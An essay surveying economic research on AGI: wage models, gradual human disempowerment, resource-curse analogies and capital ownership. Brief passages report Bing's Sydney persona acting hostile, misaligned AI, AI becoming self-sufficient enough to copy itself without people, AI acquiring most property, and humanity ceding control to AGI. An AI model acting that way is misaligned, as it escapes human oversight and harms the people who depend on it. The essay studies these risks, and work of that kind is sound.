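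This responds to the claim that human work would become worthless, whereas Barnett claims that it would pay less than people need to live. If labour receives 60% of income now, a fall to 4.5% would leave total pay unchanged only if the economy had grown about 13-fold. Albrecht is right that such growth could more than make up for a falling share, but it would also have to outpace any rise in the price of land and food.

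### Wages tied to the price of computing

Wages hold up in Restrepo's model because compute, although it grows without limit, is finite at any moment. Compute used for one job can't be used for another, so a person who does a job frees compute for other uses, and that compute is worth money.

Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for the economy to grow without limit, and if it doesn't, the value of each extra unit will rise without limit. Producing energy and food, moving goods and advancing science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. He suggests crafts, hospitality and design as examples, and thinks academic economics might also qualify.

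The economy eventually uses compute in every bottleneck job, although people may still work alongside it. The number of people is fixed and compute keeps growing, so any bottleneck left entirely to people would eventually hold everything else back. This differs from what one might expect from comparative advantage, which is that people would keep some of the bottleneck jobs and leave the rest to machines.

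Before that point, people and compute multiply each other's effect, and more of one makes the other more valuable. Afterwards they simply add up. If every kind of work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, Restrepo's result reduces to

*Y* = *v* · (*Q* + *q* · *H*),

where *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* the number of workers, *q* the compute needed to replace one worker, and *v* the output from one unit of compute. One more worker adds *v* · *q*, so that is the wage.

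Suppose a unit of compute produces $20 of output a day and it takes five units to replace a worker. Each worker then earns $100 a day. In an economy with 100 workers, growing compute would change the labour share as follows:

| Units of compute | Output per day | Total wages per day | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 50,000 | $1,010,000 | $10,000 | 1% |
| 5,000,000 | $100,010,000 | $10,000 | 0.01% |

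Nobody's pay has changed. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise someone would automate their jobs. Their jobs remain because there are enough workers to keep wages below that cost.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, that the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹, and that this total might one day reach 10⁵⁴. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. Computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to reach that range. If it reached 10⁵⁴, the human contribution would be less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

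Restrepo's finding that average wages would rise comes from a thought experiment. A small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces everything as people did before. They can earn at least their old wages there. Since a competitive economy uses its workers as productively as it can, they must add at least that much to output if they stay outside the zone. Total wages after AGI therefore can't be lower than before it.

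This applies to total wages, and individual workers' wages could still fall. In the example above, a translator who could be replaced with a tenth of a unit of compute would earn $2 a day, and a surgeon who took ten units to replace would earn $200. Restrepo also expects a rough transition if clever algorithms arrive when compute is already plentiful. Workers' wages would then include a scarcity premium, so they could lose their pay suddenly when the last task that only they could do became automatable. If compute were the scarce input instead, total wages would rise smoothly, though particular groups would still have bad periods.

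In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think workers are much less certain to benefit. The proof compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all. Today's economy is already partly automated, and people may earn more in it than they would in either of those. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and that very rich owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute.

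They also question whether compute and labour are the only limits on production. Rare earth minerals, space and energy might remain scarce whatever machines could do. Restrepo accepts that the thought experiment fails in that case, because people in the zone without AGI would have to bid against the AGI economy for the same land and materials. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

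### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine the path to full automation. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing each would take. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in capital pushes wages back up.

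For example, an economy might have 100 equally important tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 workers. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, there are 12.5 machines for each of those tasks and five workers for each of the other 20, so workers are scarce and well paid. If machines can do 91, there are about 11 machines for each automated task and about 11 workers for each human one, so workers are no longer scarcer than machines, even though nine tasks still require them. If machines can do more than 91, some workers have to take jobs that machines can also do, and all workers' wages fall to what a machine earns.

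Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend heavily on one another, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Anyone judging by the earlier trend would have expected wages to keep rising.

Korinek and Suh then simulate several futures:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
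|---|---|
| Machines automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, roughly in step with output growth of 2% a year |
| Full automation within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks to people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as capital catches up |

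Adding a fixed factor such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, changes the outcome of the first scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks can always be done only by people. The fixed factor limits how much capital is worth building, so investment eventually cannot keep up with automation.

These results are better evidence of when wages would collapse than of how far they would fall. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell (2025) points out that Korinek and Suh's method for calculating where wages end up depends on an arbitrary choice about which number to hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for human labour. A different choice could give any answer, including a high wage, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason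 for the choice made in the paper. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that labour income need not vanish as automation approaches completion, provided that capital grows fast enough or technology raises the productivity of the remaining human work enough.

### Why the models disagree

Trammell traces most of the disagreement to two assumptions. One is whether people and machines are perfect substitutes or still raise each other's productivity a little. The other is whether doubling both labour and capital doubles output (constant returns to scale) or less than doubles it.

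Three of his equations show how much this matters. In each, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* measure how productive technology makes them. Set *B* and *L* to 1 and let *AK*, the effective amount of capital, rise from 3 to 99:

| Output | Assumptions | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| (√*AK* + √*BL*)² | Constant returns, and people and machines still help each other | Rises from 2.7 to 10.9 |
| *AK* + *BL* | Constant returns and perfect substitutes | Stays at 1 |
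| √(*AK* + *BL*) | Decreasing returns and perfect substitutes | Falls from 0.25 to 0.05 |

Once AGI does all the bottleneck work, Restrepo's economy resembles the case in the second row, and Barnett's long-run economy resembles the case in the third. Trammell thinks people who expect wages to crash often assume decreasing returns without noticing. They ask why anyone would pay a decent wage if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. With constant returns, a kilowatt-hour that could do a day's work would be worth a day's pay, and the owner of the power plant would charge that much for it.

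He considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now, since natural resources receive only a small share of income. Barnett replied in the comments that he had set out almost exactly these conditions himself, and that he found them more plausible in the long run. The present share of income may be a poor guide to the long run, because land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution and could become so again in an economy that could manufacture workers.

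Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. People need tools, and an investor might prefer to put the money into a factory that has no people in it. Trammell describes an economy with both options:

*Y* = *A* · (1 − *z*)*K* + (*zK*)^*α* · (*BL*)^(1−*α*),

where *z* is the fraction of capital that goes into equipment for human workers and *α* measures how much that equipment matters. As *A* rises, robot-only production becomes more profitable and capital leaves the human sector until only the most valuable tools remain. If *α* is one-third, a fourfold rise in *A* halves the wage. To keep it steady, *B*, the technology that helps people work, has to improve at half the rate of *A*. The LessWrong essay on horses uses a similar model, and its author thinks labour would eventually become obsolete if robot productivity grew by 10% or more a year while human productivity grew by 1% or 2%.

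Restrepo's model can't show this effect, because its only inputs are compute and labour, and nobody has to choose between equipping a person and building a robot. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) describes a more general, optimistic theorem, which holds that new technology should raise average wages if capital goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. That condition could well hold for robots and computers, but land isn't manufactured, so competition among producers can't lower its price.

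Restrepo argues in a footnote that even if AGI did nothing to expand the supply of land, the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise. This is compatible with Barnett's conclusion, as the Cobb-Douglas example shows. Suppose output starts at 100, of which 60 goes to human workers and 10 to landowners. After labour and capital both grow 100-fold, human wages fall from 60 to about 38, but rents rise from 10 to about 631, so wages and rents together are more than nine times what they were. A family that lived on its wages alone would lose over a third of its income and pay 63 times as much for land.

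## The view that people would lose their bargaining power step by step

People have bargaining power when others need their work, taxes, consent or military service. Workers whose labour is worth almost nothing lose both their pay and the ability to gain anything by withholding their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people, and that AI could gradually remove this need.

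Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of human influence over institutions. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. People also have influence because institutions depend on human work and thought, so even a cruel institution eventually collapses if it stops meeting people's basic needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

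### Economy, state and culture

In a rich country, almost anyone can buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, truck drivers and baristas supply it to earn money, and customers can pay for it because they earn money from their own work. If AI did the work, most money would no longer go to workers, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want.

People would also lose their more deliberate ways of influencing companies. A strike costs an employer little if software can do the strikers' work the next morning, and an industry that people refuse to work in for moral reasons could use machines instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to automate even if they would rather not, because competitors that automate will undercut them. A company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing, whereas training a person takes years. Payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules also apply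 only to the person.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need made governments more responsive. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours.

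AI companies could replace workers as the main source of tax revenue, and machines could do the policing and fighting. Surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws that few voters could understand. Duvenaud adds that citizens who lived on state payments would have the time and motive to campaign constantly for bigger ones, which would give governments a reason to weaken these citizens.

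In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as things that spread from person to person and compete, somewhat as genes do. Customs that helped a community, such as a good way of settling disputes, tended to spread with it, while customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated ideas among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading even as it destroyed the people who believed in it.

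The chatbot character Sydney is a small and fairly harmless example of culture that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted this moody and occasionally hostile character. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting.

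### How one loss leads to another

People might try to use one system to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state's goodwill for their income, while the state would rely less on their taxes and therefore on their cooperation. The payments would solve the economic problem only as long as the state stayed responsive to its citizens, which it would have less reason to do.

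Companies can also use their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes in harmful ways, as the tobacco industry did for decades with smoking. Companies that used AI to earn most of a country's income could do the same on a larger scale, and the resulting laws and attitudes would help them automate more.

This could happen even if no AI sought power. 80,000 Hours illustrates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues with a hypothetical financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders. The firm prospers, so its rivals adopt AI too. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Each decision to defer to AI makes sense for the people making it. Duvenaud imagines a time when letting a human surgeon operate would seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it, even in a society that loved people and wanted to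 keep them in charge.

At first, people might be richer than ever but have less say. Kulveit and colleagues think their situation could get worse if machines outbid them for land and energy, or if the economy stopped maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, depleted resources or war. This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has a model that could test it.

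### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about governments and companies, based on countries that depend on income from oil and minerals. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or rebelling. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the incentive to invest in people once AI brings in the money instead.

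Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling and later collects an extra $300,000 in tax because the child grew up to earn more. If AI did all the work, the extra tax would be zero, and a government interested only in revenue would do better to spend the money on power stations. Drago and Laine use this reasoning to answer people who expect teaching to survive because parents prefer human teachers. Parents might well prefer them, but the state would have less reason to fund the schools.

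Political scientists call a country that depends mainly on income from natural resources a rentier state. Many such countries have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It has also had a long history of war, so its mineral wealth can't be the only explanation for its poverty.

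The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, make a more informative comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Their resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 was also similar, at slightly above $8,000. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

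Resource income alone therefore doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as they did in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies. In an automated state, surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat too, and with it this reason for rulers to share.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and it has one of the highest standards of living in the world. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also cites Norway as a counterexample to the fear that democracy will suffer if labour's share of income falls and workers own little capital. But the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries could easily copy Norway. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy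 since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

That is encouraging for rich democracies, which would already have their institutions when AGI arrived. However, oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norway still needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so we can't infer from its success whether a democracy would keep serving citizens it didn't need at all. Drago and Laine also expect AI to be a stronger curse than oil because AI keeps improving, whereas oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop the rest of the economy.

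### What AI still needs from people

For now, machines depend on people at least as much as people depend on them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR has proposed a milestone for the end of machines' dependence on people. An AI population would be self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres, and the ability to handle unforeseen problems.

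| What AI needs | How people provide it in 2026 | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors fund AI companies, and customers pay for their products | Automated companies that trade mainly with one another |
| Chips | Specialists run the factories, partly on know-how that nobody has written down | AI that has learned this know-how or can rediscover it by experiment |
| Electricity | Crews run power stations, mine materials and mend lines | Robots that can do this work unaided, including at remote sites |
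| Construction | Builders put up factories, data centres and power plants | Cheap general-purpose robots in very large numbers |
| Repair | Technicians fix machines, including robots | Durable robots that can repair one another |
| Legal standing | People and companies own the hardware and sign the contracts | Laws that let AI own property, or owners who leave every decision to it |

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how long most of this will take. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

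Lee's doubts are about the physical world. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Robots still struggle to pick up fragile objects, and a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use. About six years before the interview, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The hardware worked, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

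Cotra replies that a shortage of chips makes the specialists' work very profitable to automate, so companies will train AI to do it. She also suspects that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee's examples are good evidence that physical automation has been slow so far, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much of the engineering.

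Most people could lose their bargaining power well before AI became self-sufficient, much as an oil state needs people to pump the oil but not the rest of its population. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra suggests that such a society might need only a few thousand workers, while Lee thinks it would need many more, perhaps tens of millions. Even 80 million workers would be only 1% of humanity.

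Workers who only have to follow instructions could have a great deal of leverage if they organised, as dockers and miners once did, but little otherwise, because each would be easy to replace. People would lose power at different times. Office workers might lose it when AI learned their jobs, soldiers when drones replaced them, and electricians perhaps much later.

The need for people's legal standing might outlast every other need for them, but that standing might not protect them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AI own property, because owners can compete just as well by letting AI invest for them without supervision. The assets would stay in human names, but the owners' control over them would depend on how well the AI served their interests.

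### Could people defend themselves?

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people, not with everyone losing it. He doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control if AI reliably served its users, because they could ask a truthful, superhuman adviser what was happening and are few enough to strike a deal with one another. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

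This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but most people could still lose theirs. Davidson accepts that states might stop serving ordinary citizens and that power could concentrate among business executives, officials and owners of capital, even if none of them set out to seize it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described such a future to 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue and voters get richer, but a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

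Ordinary people might have AI advisers too. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, because an adviser loyal to its user could warn her about a harmful law or a manipulative film. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit replies that companies and governments would have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces a stronger legal team, but its members are human and she might outwit them. A cheap AI would have much less chance against one running on a thousand times as much computing power. Governments might also forbid citizens' advisers to help organise an effective protest.

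One reader of Kulveit's essay suggested giving every citizen an equally powerful AI representative in an enormous parliament. Another pointed out that AI advisers with similar values could coordinate far better than people can, which would weaken the usual advantage of large organisations. Kulveit agrees that advisers would help, but he thinks people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. The parliament would itself depend on such a state to set it up.

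Davidson also expects people to notice a gradual problem and respond to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related argument that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence could feed on itself but none in which it could provoke resistance. Past technologies have produced organised opposition, political movements and sudden changes of direction, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives.

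Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to lose its influence without resisting. But resistance might not restore people's influence, and it has to come while they still have some. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes earlier findings that welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from moving towards populist parties. Those workers were angry enough to change how they voted, which supports Jedlička, but a protest vote doesn't necessarily restore the bargaining power that a job provided.

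Laws could slow the process by requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue or limiting what AI may own. Kulveit and colleagues consider most such measures stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that gives up growth to protect its people may fall behind one that doesn't. Davidson thinks this pressure is manageable, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly, so each has reason to keep its promises. Hadshar also said in her interview with Qureshi that today's checks on power evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a large AI workforce might get round them.

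*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a new source of leverage to replace labour. The state would give each citizen a key to a portion of the country's compute, and only that citizen could activate that portion or lease it out. People could then withhold computing power much as workers now withhold their labour. This leverage would be less secure than labour because a government that controlled the data centres might be able to cancel a citizen's key, whereas nobody can use a worker's labour without her.

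### Would a peaceful loss of influence be a harm?

Barnett expects wages to collapse but doesn't think a peaceful loss of relative influence is necessarily bad for people, because what matters on this view is how well they live. A person could become healthier, safer and richer even as her share of control over the world shrank almost to nothing. Most people have very little control over it now. Few would call it a catastrophe that people born in 1850 have no say in how the world runs today.

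The comparison is incomplete because people born in 1850 don't have to live with today's decisions, while people who lost their influence to machines would have to live with what the machines decided. They would also have no way to object if the machines began to treat them worse. Kulveit and colleagues think giving up that influence would be an enormous loss even if people lived comfortably, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose.

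Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could increase people's control over their lives, provided the AI was aligned with them. Human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and he compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Someone who hires a good doctor gives up many decisions but is more likely to get the health she wants. She can usually dismiss the doctor, though, and it's much less clear that a society could dismiss AI systems that ran its economy and army.

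Some people would welcome machines as humanity's successors. They argue that if machines could have experiences and values as rich as ours, a future that belonged to them might be as good as one that belonged to our grandchildren. This argument depends on whether machines would have experiences at all. Bostrom has used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" to describe the alternative, a highly advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

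If the machines were conscious, their interests could become a reason to neglect people. Duvenaud imagines someone arguing that the resources keeping one "legacy human" alive could instead support millions of virtual beings who were kinder and more deserving. People who accepted that argument might stop supporting humans because they thought it was right, and the humans who depended on that support would have nothing left to bargain with.

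## The view that people would live well on ownership and transfers

Many people who expect wages to collapse still expect almost everyone to live better than before, on dividends, rent, pensions and government payments. If output grew many times over, a small share of it could support everyone even if human work earned nothing.

The heads of several leading AI companies hold some version of this view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that governments have had to weigh help for the poor against economic growth because growth was fragile. He thinks AI could make growth so fast and robust that the main problem would be sharing its benefits. He calls lasting job losses dangerous and wants policy to slow them, but he writes that if they came anyway, "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity."

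Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, proposed a public fund in April 2026 that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls this and its other proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". Elon Musk sounds more confident. At the White House in September 2026, he said that AI and robots would most likely bring abundance and a "universal high income", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. But when the investor Peter Diamandis asked him in January how to get there without social unrest, Musk answered that we'll "have universal high income and social unrest", as Diamandis (2026) recounts in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*.

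### How small a share would be enough

World output is now about $110 trillion a year. If it grew tenfold, to $1,100 trillion, sharing 2% of it equally among 8.3 billion people would give each person about $2,650 a year, or $7 a day. Sharing 10% would give each person about $13,250 a year. To pay everyone that much today, governments would have to hand out the world's entire output.

The case therefore depends on how much the economy grows and how soon. Output takes about 116 years to grow tenfold at 2% a year, 24 years at 10%, and 9 years at 30%. People who lost their wages early in this period would need a much larger share of a smaller economy.

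What the money can buy also matters. Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* that Musk wants the US Treasury to pay people directly, and that he argues the extra goods made by AI and robots would keep these payments from causing inflation. That could work for goods that machines can make in ever larger amounts, but land is different. In the Cobb-Douglas economy described earlier, rents rise in step with output. If output grew tenfold again, a payment fixed at $2,650 would rent only a tenth as much land, while a payment fixed at 2% of output would rent as much as before.

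### When capital no longer needs workers

Growth on this scale could support everyone, but it wouldn't determine who owned the machines. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel address ownership in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), starting from an argument the French economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. He argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute wealth or wars destroy it.

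Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When investors buy more hammers but the number of workers stays the same, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. Wealthy people who accumulated capital therefore pushed down their own returns and raised other people's wages. In rich countries, capital's share of income has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

Robots that could run, repair and build other robots would end this correction. They would stay useful however many there were, and adding more would no longer make human workers scarcer or better paid. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, as in Restrepo's model, and differences in how much people saved would compound.

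Suppose two neighbours each own $100,000 of shares that return 10% a year, and neither earns a wage. One reinvests 90% of her returns, so her wealth grows by 9% a year. The other reinvests half, so his grows by 5%.

| Years | Wealth of the neighbour who saves 90% | Wealth of the neighbour who saves 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 |
| 25 | $862,000 | $339,000 | 2.5 |
| 50 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | 6.5 |
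| 100 | $553 million | $13 million | 42 |

Both neighbours become rich, so this example is not an argument against abundance. But a third neighbour who started with nothing would still have nothing after a century unless someone gave her money.

Higher returns for the wealthy would widen the gap further. If the first neighbour earned 12% instead of 10%, she would have about $16.9 million after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences to persist, partly because many of the fastest-growing companies sell shares only to large private investors. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

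Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If capital became the only source of income, income would be at least about as unequal as wealth is now. The highest recorded national figure for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

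About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorer half of US households own 1% of all household-owned public shares. Housing makes up about half of that group's assets. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would be a poor investment in an automated economy, because it doesn't help produce robots, computers or energy. Anyone who sold their assets and spent the money would have no wages from which to rebuild their savings.

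Poor countries could be in a similar position. Over the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machinery and employ underused workers more productively. If machines didn't need workers, that advantage would disappear, and each country's relative income would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources.

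Simple calculations of abundance have a serious gap because they leave out the fact that the world does not share one treasury. The public funds that Sanders and OpenAI have proposed would pay US citizens, about 4% of humanity.

### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The example of the two neighbours shows why the tax would have to be progressive. If the government taxed both at 4% of their wealth a year, hers would grow by 5% and his by 1%, so the ratio between them would keep rising. If it taxed only her, both fortunes would grow by 5%. Trammell and Patel would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should discourage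 saving less than a tax on capital would.

The tax would have to be global because owners could easily move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all new investment in the other. If her investments return 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade. If they return 100%, this will take at most a year. Robot factories could also go to places with few people or little education. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow all the others combined, which would then have little power to force it to adopt the tax.

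In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that workers could end up bearing the cost of a tax on capital even if every country took part. Savers put money into machines only if the return after tax is high enough, perhaps 3–5% a year. If a tax pushes the return below that, they spend the money instead. There are then fewer machines, so people who work with them earn less.

For example, suppose savers require a 5% return after tax, and capital receives 30% of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy. If the government takes half of all returns, capital has to earn 10% before tax. The return is proportional to *K*⁻⁰·⁷, so it doubles when the capital stock has shrunk to 37% of its old size. Wages are proportional to *K*⁰·³, so they fall to 74% of their old level. If output was 100 before the tax, workers' pay drops from 70 to 52, and the tax raises about 11. Even if workers received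 all the revenue, they would have about 63, less than the 70 they earned before.

This objection is strong for the years before full automation, which Albrecht cares most about, but weaker for the economy Trammell and Patel describe. If machines could produce everything without people, wages would no longer depend on how many machines there were. If capital returned 30% a year, a tax that took half the return would still leave savers 15%, so they would keep investing. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth.

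Albrecht also doubts that returns would stay so high. An AI chip loses value when a better one appears, and he considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. If savers also want 3% a year for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price every year, no matter how many machines already exist. If returns fell below that, owners would stop adding capital, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%. Workers would then receive 20% to 30% of income instead of nothing. In an economy ten times as large, 25% of output would pay them about four times what 60% pays now.

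In notes added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define "full automation" as an economy that doesn't need human labour, though people in it might still work for very high wages. They also discuss a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally. In an economy driven only by capital, the tax wouldn't discourage saving, because it would fall equally on spending now and spending later. It could pay for everyone's living costs, but ownership would still become more concentrated. Whether the tax is enough therefore depends on whether the aim is to keep people comfortable or to keep wealth from giving a few people power over the rest.

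### Who would own and govern

Taxing capital helps people only if they still control the government that collects the tax. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions. But he points out that they also assume, without saying so, that people survive, keep most of the capital, and make sensible decisions in a world of far more capable machines, and that people's property claims hold even for someone who owns a galaxy.

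Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. They might also be the best savers. An AI that spent nothing on itself would reinvest all of its returns, so its wealth would grow faster than even a thrifty person's.

He still grants the central claim of the abundance case, that if people stayed in control and could enforce a tax, a very small one would give everyone alive an extraordinarily comfortable life. He would happily accept having a thousand times what he has now while other people owned galaxies, but he takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power.

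Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of workers' economic power, because the ability to cause destruction can also give people power. They compare this to exercise, since people used to stay fit by working and now some go to the gym. Kulveit replied that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have good reason to reduce the danger from its own population. His reply seems right about that kind of threat, but it leaves open whether laws and institutions set up earlier could protect people even if they posed no threat.

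In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whether today's rich would stay richer than everyone else forever. He is responding to an essay on the blog *No Set Gauge*. That essay predicts that everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so fortunes would keep their relative sizes and nobody could move up by working or starting a company.

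Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt, most of which he calls science fiction. The one he finds "pretty likely" is that governments would stay democratic and large fortunes would be taxed by voters, who would no longer need to reward investors for creating growth. In other scenarios, rich people divide their wealth among thousands of children, or settlers on distant planets never meet anyone richer than themselves.

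He also imagines an early boom in which everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold annually. Someone who invested half the first payment would have $25 million a year later, while someone who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. After a thousand years, people born before the boom would be far richer than people born later. People's wealth rankings would change a great deal, but the gaps in wealth would become enormous, for the reason Trammell and Patel give.

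### Ways of sharing the income

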